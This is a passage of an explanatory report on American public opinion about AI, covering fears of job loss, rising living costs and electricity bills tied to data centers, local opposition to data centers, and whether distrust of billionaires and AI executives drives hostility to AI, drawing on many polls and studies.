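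Tests based on exposure to AI also depend on how researchers estimate that exposure. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of which occupations AI threatens and finds that their forecasts differ widely. If experts can't agree on who is at risk, workers can hardly base their opinion of AI on an accurate idea of their own risk. This may be why nearly equal shares of blue-collar (73%) and white-collar (71%) workers told Quinnipiac they expected fewer job opportunities, even though AI mostly does office work at present.

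### Losing more than a paycheck

Some of the fear of losing work is not about money. In his four-country survey in June and July 2026, Jacobs asked people how important pay, purpose, the company of others and status were to their working lives, and grouped most of them by what they valued most. A third mainly valued the work itself, 26% pay and benefits, 23% the community and 17% status. Americans cared more about money, with 38% valuing pay and benefits most and 34% the work itself. These proportions were similar across income levels.

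Most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their full salary, but 20% would stay even for 120% of it. People who valued the work itself wanted a median of 80% of their salary to leave, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for pay. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six including people who refused every offer. Valuing work for more than its pay is therefore common, but for most people that extra value does not seem to be worth a large sum.

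In Jacobs' results, people who worked mainly for pay were the most negative about AI's effect on politics and the most in favor of redistribution and of dismantling existing institutions. But expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry made a bigger difference to the views of people who worked for purpose, community or status. Among them, the belief that the political system is rigged rose most steeply with that expectation. A guaranteed income might therefore calm some workers but do little for others who feel that AI is taking away their place in society.

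These are correlations, and pessimism may again be a confounder. The group sizes also depend partly on how Jacobs classified the roughly 2,000 people who gave their highest score to more than one motive. He assigned them to whichever of those motives was rarer, usually one other than pay. The survey therefore probably understates how many people work mainly for money, although he reports consistent results without this rule. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

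People can also dislike what AI does to a job they keep. In Quinnipiac's poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and schedules. According to The Next Web (2026), 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the public told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. A poll about job losses would miss the complaint of a worker who expects to keep her job but spend her days correcting a machine's drafts.

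### Does the labor market justify the fear?

There is some evidence that AI is already making it harder to start a career. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Another is that companies hired unusually many office workers in 2021 and 2022 and then needed fewer new ones.

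The evidence for large job losses is much weaker. The Stanford team's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and Antoniades and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from research up to 2025, which showed that firms adopting AI generally grew and wanted more labor. Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reported that about 21% of employees told Gallup of layoffs at their company in early 2026, but they did not see AI as driving the cuts. Gallup found that people who used AI at least monthly seemed better protected from layoffs, though their skills or type of job may explain this. Americans' fears about AI and jobs thus fit the evidence on hiring better than that on layoffs, and young people, who have the most trouble getting hired, are also the most pessimistic.

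### Did the industry frighten people itself?

Krugman blames the industry's own warnings, such as Amodei's in May 2025, for part of AI's unpopularity. Other executives made similar forecasts that summer. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told employees that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce within a few years, and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said AI would replace half of white-collar workers in the United States.

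The executives' forecasts may have added to the fear of losing work, but they did not create it. Fear rose between Quinnipiac's two polls, one taken before the forecasts and one after. But in 2024, when most public messages about AI were still positive, 64% of Americans already expected fewer jobs. Antoniades and colleagues cite research finding that political and business leaders seldom linked AI to unemployment in the period after ChatGPT's release. In Gallup's polling, 20% of people feared for their own job in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, and the share rose only over the following year.

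Companies' layoffs may have frightened people more than their predictions did. The Next Web reported that Meta and Microsoft together cut 23,000 positions on a single day in April 2026, and that both gave investment in AI as the reason. *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe* (Zillman, 2026) quotes an executive coach who said her clients' worries seemed to spike whenever big companies announced layoffs. After a separate round of cuts, Microsoft insisted that AI was not replacing the workers. A company can cut staff to pay for data centers even if AI does none of their work, but an employee laid off for that reason is still likely to blame AI. Berkowitz cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. They can't always know the true reason for a job loss, so the figure shows how widely people blame AI rather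 than how many jobs it has taken.

Some people have evidently accepted the forecasts. Lomax (2026) reported in *AI job displacement risks civil unrest, UK study warns* that six in ten people in a British study believed automation would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar roles within five years, which is almost exactly what Amodei predicted. But if the researchers took the wording from him, the result shows only that people found his forecast believable when they heard it.

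Messages about job loss can also change political attitudes. In experiments in the United States and Britain, described in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, people who read that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The experiments did not test forecasts by the people who build AI. Golin and Rauh found that it made little difference whether a risk estimate was attributed to experts or to workers like the respondent, though the workers' opinion had slightly more effect on support for redistribution. If that holds for AI, people may be more frightened by a friend who can't find a job than by a chief executive's forecast.

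By August 2026, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* described technology leaders as desperately trying to calm the fear of job losses. Reassurance can work, since people became less concerned when Arntz and Blesse gave them scientifically grounded information about automation's likely effects on work. But that information came from researchers with nothing to sell, and people may be less ready to accept reassurance from executives who were recently predicting mass unemployment.

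## Do people blame AI for the cost of living?

Most Americans have not lost work to AI, but nearly all pay more than they used to for food, housing and electricity. Consumer prices rose 22% in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. At 2% a year, the Federal Reserve's target, they would have risen about 10%. A family that spent $5,000 a month in October 2021 now needs $6,100 to buy the same things, about $580 more than if inflation had stayed on target.

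Inflation was still high in 2026. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.7% for September. Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026) explains that there is no annual rate for October because a government shutdown interrupted price collection a year earlier. Fuel drove much of the increase, but Scripps News' *US inflation rises more than expected, raising likelihood of Fed rate hike* (2026) reports that groceries, electricity, airfares and streaming services also cost more in October.

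Average hourly pay rose about as much as prices between late 2021 and late 2025, so the average worker gained little from four years of raises. Many people did worse than average. Prices rose 3.7% over the year to September 2026, so anyone whose pay rose by less could afford less than a year earlier.

Electricity prices have risen faster than most. Rapley's figure of 40% over five years would turn a $100 monthly bill into $140. EconoTimes' *U.S. October CPI Beats Forecasts as Electricity Prices Rise 0.9%* (2026) reports that electricity prices rose 0.9% in October 2026 alone, more than twice as much as prices overall. Cygnal's *The New Politics of Power* (2026) found that 53% of likely voters considered even a $5 to $10 grid fee a strain.

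### Electronics, mortgages and personalized prices

AI has made some electronics more expensive. Data centers need huge numbers of memory chips, and chipmakers can't expand their factories quickly, so everyone who buys memory pays more. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concluded that demand from AI had been pushing prices up for two years and that the increases were now reaching consumer electronics. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, adds that expensive chips are also hurting carmakers. But most people buy a laptop or phone only every few years, so these increases are a small part of a household's budget.

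AI may also raise the cost of borrowing. Krugman explains that when unemployment is low, borrowers already use most of the available savings, so anyone who wants to borrow much more has to offer lenders a higher interest rate, which other borrowers then have to match. Economists call this crowding out and usually blame government deficits for it. Krugman thinks AI companies are now crowding out other borrowers and are the main cause of the recent rise in long-term rates. The American Prospect (2026) puts their debt at about $3 trillion. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (Dallas Fed, 2026), De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls also see signs in the bond market of pressure from data center borrowing.

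This could cost some families more than any effect on their power bill. Raising the rate on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage from 6.5% to 7% adds about $100 a month. But only new borrowers pay it, and AI can't be responsible for most of the rise in mortgage rates since the pandemic. The American Prospect compares rates of about 3% in 2020 and 2021 with just under 7% in August 2026. Most of that increase came in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and AI investment had not yet grown rapidly. A mortgage offer also doesn't show how much of the rate is due to AI, so probably few people blame it.

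Some politicians worry that companies will use AI for personalized pricing, which means using a shopper's data to estimate how much they will pay and setting the price accordingly. The New Republic mentions that progressives in Congress have included the issue in their affordability plans. It seems to have had little effect on public opinion of AI so far. People argue much more about electricity, because they get regular bills and can see the data centers.

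### How a data center changes its neighbors' bills

Some of a utility's costs, such as fuel, grow with the amount of electricity it sells, while others, such as poles, wires and staff, stay about the same. Regulators let the utility charge its customers enough to cover both, plus a profit.

A data center can lower its neighbors' electricity bills because it buys a lot of power, which lets the utility spread its fixed costs over more sales. It can also raise their bills, because the utility may have to build substations, transmission lines or power plants to serve it and may share the cost among all its customers. If the data center uses up the cheapest electricity, the utility also has to buy from more expensive plants.

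Suppose that each year a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), which cost $40 each to generate. If every customer pays the same price, it has to charge $140 per MWh. A household that uses 10 MWh a year, close to the American average, pays $1,400. Then a data center opens and buys 2 million MWh a year.

| Case | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Generating cost per MWh | Price per MWh | Household's yearly bill |
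|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.00 billion | 10 million MWh | $40 | $140.00 | $1,400 |
| Data center, with spare capacity on the grid | $1.05 billion | 12 million MWh | $40 | $127.50 | $1,275 |
| Data center, with new lines and plants | $1.30 billion | 12 million MWh | $45 | $153.33 | $1,533 |

The household saves $125 a year if the grid has room for the data center and pays $133 more if it does not. As long as generation costs stay at $40, the data center lowers bills if it adds less than $200 million a year to fixed costs and raises them if it adds more.

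If the company pays the whole $300 million for the new lines and plants but nothing toward the older system, the household still pays $45 instead of $40 for each MWh the utility generates, so its bill is $1,450. A company can therefore pay for everything the utility builds for it and still make its neighbors' electricity more expensive.

In some regions, bills can also rise because of capacity auctions. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, pays power plants to promise to be available when demand is highest. Each plant names a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. It then pays every plant it accepted the highest price among those offers.

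This makes the total cost very sensitive to extra demand. Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts and can get them for $50 per megawatt a day, or $5 million in total. Data centers then add 5 gigawatts of demand, and the next available plants charge $250. All 105 gigawatts now cost $250 per megawatt, so a 5% rise in demand increases the total to about $26 million a day. The data centers pay $1.25 million of that, while everyone else pays $20 million more than before. Auctions also rely on forecasts, so people can end up paying for data centers that have not opened yet or never will.

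### Have data centers raised bills so far?

Data centers have raised electricity costs in the region served by the grid operator PJM. Its capacity auction for the year that began in June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to existing and forecast data centers, after calculating what the auction would have cost without them. That $9.3 billion is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay much of it.

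National evidence points the other way. Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that, after inflation, electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most. This is consistent with utilities spreading their fixed costs over more sales. Where prices rose sharply, the economists found other causes, such as the cost of wildfires in California. A report by Charles River Associates, another consulting firm, found that data centers had not yet raised prices nationally but had contributed to higher prices in PJM, according to E&E News.

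These findings are compatible because the comparison of states ended in 2024, before PJM's expensive auction affected bills, and many utilities probably still had spare capacity. People in Pennsylvania or Ohio, which PJM serves, therefore have good reason to blame data centers for part of their bill, while people in most other states have less. This could change as spare capacity runs out. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*, cite a Lawrence Berkeley estimate that data centers could use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030.

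### Whom do people blame?

Few Americans mainly blame AI for their current bills. The Center Square asked 2,569 registered voters in March 2026 what they blamed for rising electricity costs. Only 15% chose AI data centers, while 27% chose general inflation. Another 22% said companies were using data centers as an excuse to raise profits. The Center Square adds this group to the 15% and reports that 37% blame data centers, but people who call data centers an excuse are blaming the companies.

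Cygnal's result was similar, with 38% of likely voters blaming utilities first. Both polls seem to have given people a list of answers, so even fewer might have named data centers unprompted.

Most Americans expect a data center in their area to raise their electricity bills. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans by Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, in which 66% said a local data center would raise electricity prices and 8% said it would lower them. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 8,512 adults a more general question, and 38% said data centers were bad for home energy costs, while 6% said they were good. Many people apparently have no view on how data centers in general affect energy costs, but expect prices to rise if one comes to their area.

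People can blame their utility for their current bills and still expect a nearby data center to raise future ones. Living near a data center can't explain most of this worry. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid cites a Milltown Partners survey of nearly 7,000 voters in which two-thirds gave rising bills as a reason to oppose data centers, although only a small fraction of opponents lived near one.

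Even a small increase in energy bills reduces support for local data centers. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 percentage points and the next $45 by only 11. Many people seem to object to paying anything at all toward a rich company's electricity, because the much larger sum should have made far more difference if they were simply weighing costs against benefits. That would make their grievance as much about fairness as about money. Another explanation is that some supporters had not thought about their bills until they were asked about them.

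In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. In polls about AI in general, people usually worry more about jobs. So people associate AI with job losses and data centers with higher bills, and either worry can look like the main one depending on whether a poll asks about AI or data centers.

### Opposition to data centers

Polls disagree about how many Americans oppose data centers, but the recent ones find that more people oppose than support building them in their own communities. In a poll by America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns on climate change, more people supported than opposed building data centers in the United States, but the reverse was true for their own community.

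| Poll | Date | Location of the data center | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in Draeger | By February 2026 | Your area | 37% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | Your area | 21% | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | Your area | 14% | 61% |
| America Is All In | By July 2026 | United States | 43% | 34% |
| America Is All In | By July 2026 | Your community | 35% | 44% |
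| ABC News | October 2026 | United States | | About two-thirds |

Only Annenberg asked the same question twice, so the 12-point increase it found is the best evidence that opposition has grown. That was the largest change on any AI question in its surveys. Majorities of both parties were opposed, and opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%.

Most people want conditions or limits on data centers rather than an end to them. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, offered registered voters three positions in its July *National Tracking Poll* (2026). 14% said communities should support construction, 29% said they should limit it, and 42% said data centers had benefits but needed stronger rules. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports a July poll of 3,424 adults by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago. Most Democrats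 and most Republicans wanted data centers to pay for grid upgrades and wanted to limit the number of new ones.

If a lack of money makes people oppose data centers, working-class people should be more opposed than others, but support for a pause in construction was hardly higher among working-class voters than among voters as a whole. The New Republic reports a June 2026 poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters, commissioned by the advocacy group Working Families Power. The poll defined working class by income, education, type of work, homeownership and savings, so it probably reached people who struggle with living costs. Respondents worried about utility bills, and 60% wanted a pause to study the effects of construction. Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank that worked with Blue Rose Research, found that 58% of all voters supported a moratorium.

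Some evidence points the other way. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), from a group that wants more data centers built, found that 24% of voters without a college degree viewed them favorably, compared with 36% of graduates. Graduates have higher incomes on average, but they also use AI more at work, and either could explain the difference. A better test would compare people in places where bills have risen sharply with similar people in places where bills have not.

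### Is it bills, water, noise or AI itself?

Ansolabehere tried to measure which expectations about data centers matter most for public support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. But people who expected higher prices also tended to expect other harms. When he adjusted for expected effects on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link between expected prices and support fell by about half. The expected effect on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

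This probably understates the importance of bills. "Quality of life" is vague enough to include money, so someone who expects to pay more for power may well say life in the town will get worse. Ansolabehere's adjustment would then count part of the effect of bills as an effect of quality of life. The result is good evidence that people also care about other things, but not that bills matter little.

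He also asked about other large projects and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, below e-commerce warehouses (0.61) and car factories (0.57) but well above petrochemical plants (0.37). In late 2025, Americans judged data centers much as they judged other industrial projects, and any dislike of AI did not make them unusually unpopular. One reason is that nearly two-thirds expected a data center to create long-term jobs. They may be disappointed, since Krugman points out that employment in the industry category that includes data centers has fallen since November 2022. About two-thirds of the money spent on a large AI campus goes to computers and related equipment rather than to the building and its power supply.

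Online discussions also contain a mixture of complaints. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used an AI model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers. It labeled 31% as opposed, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no side. They then grouped the opposed posts by argument:

- the amount of water and electricity that data centers use: 43%
- secrecy and conflict over how officials approve them: 34%
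- political calls to pause or stop construction: 13%
- who benefits and who pays: 8%

Posts about who pays were the smallest of the four groups, although the groups shared much of their vocabulary and "electricity" was among the top words in three of them. No group formed around fear of what AI will do to jobs or society. But the method may overstate how common concern about resources is among opponents. The researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about water, electricity or money as opposition, even if its author did not object to the project. Reddit users are also not typical of people who live near data centers, and some of the posts were about Canada.

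Water seems to worry people nearly as much as bills do. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities were extremely or very concerned about both electricity prices and the water supply in places with data centers. When America Is All In asked people to pick their top three concerns, 38% chose utility costs and 27% chose water. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive", so the worry is reasonable in some towns but not others.

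Opinion of AI explains only some of the opposition to data centers. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month, even though heavy users were far more positive about AI's effect on the country. Opposition to data centers also rose by 12 points in four months while views of AI stayed about the same. This stability is a problem for Krugman's argument in September that hostility to AI began with people who didn't want a data center nearby and then spread to the technology as a whole. If he were right, views of AI should have become more negative in those months. Concern about AI also jumped in 2023, before most Americans had any reason to think about data centers.

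Still, AI seems to make data centers less popular. Rainey Center found that 60% of voters supported building them to keep email storage free, but support dropped when the purpose was AI. People may also judge AI's environmental effects more harshly because they dislike it. In the AP-NORC poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, and they had also been turning against AI for other reasons. About three in ten were that concerned about meat production or air travel, though meat production causes far more greenhouse gas emissions than data centers do.

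### Do promises to pay for power change minds?

Technology companies have responded to complaints about electricity bills. In January 2026, according to Koyama and colleagues, Microsoft promised to seek electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, so that households would not have to pay it. On March 4, several large developers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which President Trump had announced, and committed to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need.

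The Rainey Center described the pledge to 1,010 registered voters in May, and 56% supported it while 14% opposed it. More voters said the pledge made them more supportive of data centers than said it made them less supportive, by a margin of 22 points. The margin was 31 points for a statement that modern data centers recycle their water, so reassurance about bills was not the most persuasive message.

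These results probably overstate what a promise can achieve. The Rainey Center told people that the pledge would keep local electricity prices from rising, which opponents doubt. It also asked people whether their view had changed instead of comparing them with a group that had not heard the message. People often tell pollsters that a pleasant fact has impressed them. Some promises also conflict. Koyama and colleagues note that cooling systems that reuse water can need more electricity, so a company that calms fears about water may add to the demand for power.

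Many people don't trust a voluntary pledge. In Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge a binding law, and only 15% thought the voluntary version was enough. Center for American Progress found that 70% of voters supported requiring data centers to pay their fair share, while 56% supported a voluntary version. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 93% supported the voluntary version and 42% the mandatory one, compared with 17% and 97% of Kamala Harris voters. The two policies have the same aim, so voters were probably reacting to the politicians they associated with each policy as well as to its effect on their bills.

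The pledge also had little chance to change minds, since only 9% of voters in May had heard that companies had signed it. Local opposition in Annenberg's surveys kept growing after March, and by August both New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. If companies keep their promises, people will only slowly notice that their bills are rising less than they feared, and they will have no easy way of knowing why.

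## Does distrust of billionaires turn people against AI?

In the Politico poll about data centers, the first $5 added to a monthly energy bill reduced support more than the next $45, perhaps because people resented paying anything toward a rich company's electricity. According to the owners claim, this resentment extends to AI as a whole. Josh Marshall suggested in Talking Points Memo that opposition to AI might have become part of the argument over wealth inequality. That would explain much of the opposition only if many Americans distrust the very rich and this distrust affects what they think of AI. There is good evidence that many do distrust the very rich, but only weak evidence that it affects their view of AI.

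### What Americans think of billionaires

About half of Americans want the government to reduce billionaires' share of the country's wealth. In YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), a March survey of 1,097 adult citizens, 52% were in favor, 26% were opposed and 22% were unsure. Support was 49% thirteen months earlier in YouGov's *Billionaires* (2025), so it hardly changed overall, but the gap between the parties widened.

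| View | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce billionaires' share of wealth (all) | 49% | 52% |
| Democrats | 72% | 82% |
| Independents | 44% | 53% |
| Republicans | 32% | 24% |
| Billionaires pay too little tax (all) | 58% | 64% |
| Billionaires are more likely than others to work hard (all) | 29% | 22% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 40 points to 58. YouGov interviewed only 300 to 400 people from each party, so chance could explain the decline among Republicans but probably not the rise among Democrats.

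Many Republicans distrust the very rich but don't want the government to take their money. In the 2026 survey, 60% of Republicans thought the rich had too much political power, and 65% agreed that extreme wealth inevitably corrupts at some level. A Republican could therefore resent the people who own AI companies and still oppose redistribution.

Americans are also ambivalent about whether billionaires should exist. While 45% agreed that a fair society would have none, 41% disagreed. Only 29% thought every billionaire was a policy failure. Another question found that 36% thought most billionaires deserved their money, and the same share called billionaires the engine of the economy. People distinguish between individual billionaires. Half had a favorable opinion of the investor Warren Buffett and a quarter an unfavorable one, with almost no difference between the parties.

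### Do the same groups dislike AI?

If distrust of billionaires turned people against AI, the groups that most want to reduce billionaires' wealth should also be the most negative about AI. YouGov ran a separate survey on technology in February and March 2026, so we can compare the results of the two surveys.

| Group | Want government to reduce billionaires' share of wealth | Net favorability of AI's effect on society |
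|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 82% | −20 |
| Republicans | 24% | −6 |
| Aged 18–29 | 55% | −9 |
| Aged 65 and older | 43% | −14 |
| College degree | 60% | −14 |
| No college degree | 48% | −14 |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 56% | −7 |
| Family income under $50,000 | 49% | −15 |

Only the difference between the parties fits the idea that distrust of billionaires turns people against AI. Graduates are keener than other people to reduce billionaires' wealth but no more negative about AI. High earners are slightly keener than low earners but, if anything, less negative about AI. Young people are less negative about AI than older people in this survey, although most other polls find the reverse. Black adults were more likely than white adults to want billionaires' share reduced (72% against 48%), but Black respondents in Blue Rose's polling were more optimistic about AI's future development.

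Democrats and Republicans differ by 58 points over billionaires but by only 14 points over AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a larger AI gap of 24 points in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That is still less than half the gap over billionaires. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, also describe concern about the speed of AI development as bipartisan.

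Polls of Republicans offer a rough check on how much resentment of wealth could explain opposition to AI. In the October ABC poll, 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, while YouGov found that 24% wanted the government to reduce billionaires' wealth. So at least about half of the Republicans who call AI bad seem not to want this, although some may resent billionaires for other reasons.

The timing is also a problem for the claim that distrust of billionaires turns people against AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share wanting to reduce billionaires' wealth rose by 3 points. Resentment of billionaires could still have contributed if people who already felt it began to see AI as a billionaires' project.

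These comparisons can't show whether the same individuals hold both views, because YouGov put the questions in separate surveys.

### Who will get the money?

Most Americans expect the gains from AI to go to a minority. *AI at Work* (2026), by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reported an Ipsos survey in which 51% of workers thought that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) described a May poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it was very likely to. Blue Rose Research (2026) also concluded that people worry they won't benefit from AI.

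Expecting shareholders to collect most of the gains from AI is different from distrusting billionaires. An investor who expects this may be pleased, while a nurse who expects it may blame her hospital's managers, who are well paid but not billionaires.

Many people would like a share of AI's wealth. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reported a June survey by the polling firm Verasight in which nearly seven in ten respondents supported making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when people heard that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea. JUST Capital, which ranks companies by how well they treat workers and the public, found that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate.

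These percentages are higher than the 52% who want to reduce billionaires' wealth, so some supporters may mind being left out more than other people's fortunes. The wording may also have raised support, since people like the sound of a benefit for everyone. Either way, wanting a share in AI companies is not the same as opposing AI, because the stock is worth having only if the companies succeed.

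### Do people dislike the people who run AI companies?

Most Americans have an opinion of the best-known technology billionaires, but far fewer have one of the people who run the leading AI companies.

| Person | Poll | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neutral or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | YouGov, March 2026 | 37% | 53% | 10% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | YouGov, March 2026 | 24% | 61% | 14% |
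| Jeff Bezos | YouGov, March 2026 | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Larry Ellison | YouGov, March 2026 | 13% | 26% | 60% |
| Sam Altman | Tech Oversight, June 2025 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Sam Altman | Verasight, April 2026 | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| Dario Amodei | Verasight, April 2026 | 12% | 13% | 74% |

The two results for Altman, the head of OpenAI, differ mainly because the polls offered different answers. In Tech Oversight's *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025), people without a favorable or unfavorable view could say only that they were not sure. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) also let them say that they had never heard of him or felt neither way, and its unfavorable share was 22 points lower. People who know little about Altman apparently lean against him when pressed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the polls were ten months apart and Tech Oversight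 campaigns against large technology companies. Even so, Tech Oversight (2026) found in January that 34% viewed Zuckerberg favorably and 49% unfavorably, which was less negative than YouGov's figures.

Personal dislike of Altman can't explain most of AI's unpopularity. In Verasight's poll, 28% viewed him unfavorably, while in ABC's poll, 57% said AI was bad for society. Even if everyone who disliked Altman also thought AI was bad for society, they would make up only about half of AI's critics. Dislike of Amodei explains even less, since half of Americans had not heard of him, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

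Musk is famous enough that views of him could affect views of AI, and his company makes the chatbot Grok, but opinions of him are sharply divided by party. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 76% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats viewed him favorably. If people judged AI by Musk, most Republicans would like it. Zuckerberg is a more plausible source of hostility to AI because majorities of both parties dislike him, though people knew him for Facebook long before he invested heavily in AI.

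People may instead distrust AI executives as a class. Common Dreams (2026) reported a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they did not trust the heads of seven companies involved in AI, including Altman, Musk and Amodei. TechSpot reports the share who did trust each of five of these executives, and the range was narrow, from 31% for Altman to 24% for Amodei. Few people know anything about Amodei, yet he was the least trusted of the five, so many young adults seem to have reacted to his job rather than to him.

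Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans in May whether they had strong feelings about six of the companies, and most didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, surveillance and putting profit before the public good. Musk, by contrast, did provoke strong feelings.

Party politics also changes what people think of a company. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Altman ran OpenAI in both years, but the U.S. president had changed.

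Brian Merchant's view that people see AI as an extension of an unfair economy fits this evidence better than the idea that they have particular billionaires in mind. The AI populists Jasmine Sun describes could still be common, since people can resent an elite without being able to name its members.

### Trust in companies and support for slowing AI

Gallup found that 27% of people trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier but slightly more than in 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets.

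The study *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* shows how such trust relates to support for slowing AI. Its data are now old, since they come from the AIMS survey (short for Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) of mid-2023. The researchers measured trust in companies with three questions, which were about:

- how much people trusted the companies behind AI systems
- whether the creators of programs such as GPT-4 put safety over profits
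- whether an AI's creators could control all current and future versions of it

On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in companies was 3.3 and average support for slowing AI was 4.8. People who trusted companies more were less likely to support slowing AI. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in trust in companies went with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in support, while the same rise in trust in government went with an increase of 0.23. Both estimates adjust for demographics, political outlook, exposure to AI and other kinds of trust. Presumably, people who trust the government expect it to regulate AI competently, and people who trust companies see less need for regulation.

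Also controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was halved the figure for trust in companies, to 0.14. Distrust of the companies may lead people to think AI is dangerous, or people who already think it is dangerous may come to distrust whoever makes it. A single survey can't establish which.

The study is also weak evidence about billionaires, because its questions concerned safety and control. A person could think Amodei is honest and generous but still doubt that anyone can control advanced AI. Neither income nor political outlook predicted support for slowing AI when the researchers looked only at demographic differences. That counts against resentment of the rich as the main cause of that support in 2023, though the parties have moved apart since then.

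### An experiment on the image of the rich

An experiment by Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2024), in *Billionaire Superstar*, tested whether changing people's image of a billionaire changes the policies they want. The researchers, who revised the paper in 2025, surveyed 9,013 Americans online in early 2024. Each person answered questions about Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates or Michael Bloomberg. The researchers then showed some of them one of four messages, chosen at random, and showed the others nothing:

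- **Luck:** The message suggested that the fortune did not come only from honest hard work. For Bezos, it quoted him saying that luck played a major role in Amazon's success. For Gates, it described the accusation that he stole the idea for Windows.
- **Spending:** People saw a picture and description of the billionaire's home, such as Gates's $130 million mansion, which has a trampoline room.
- **Fortune:** The message compared the billionaire's earnings with a typical American's. Spread over every hour since he became a billionaire, Gates's gains came to $348,015 an hour.
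- **Taxes:** People read that the 25 richest Americans paid an average tax rate of 16%, while a worker earning $45,000 paid 21%.

Everyone then chose a tax rate for incomes above $10 million. People who saw no message chose 42.5% on average, compared with an actual top rate of 37%. The table shows how each message changed the answers.

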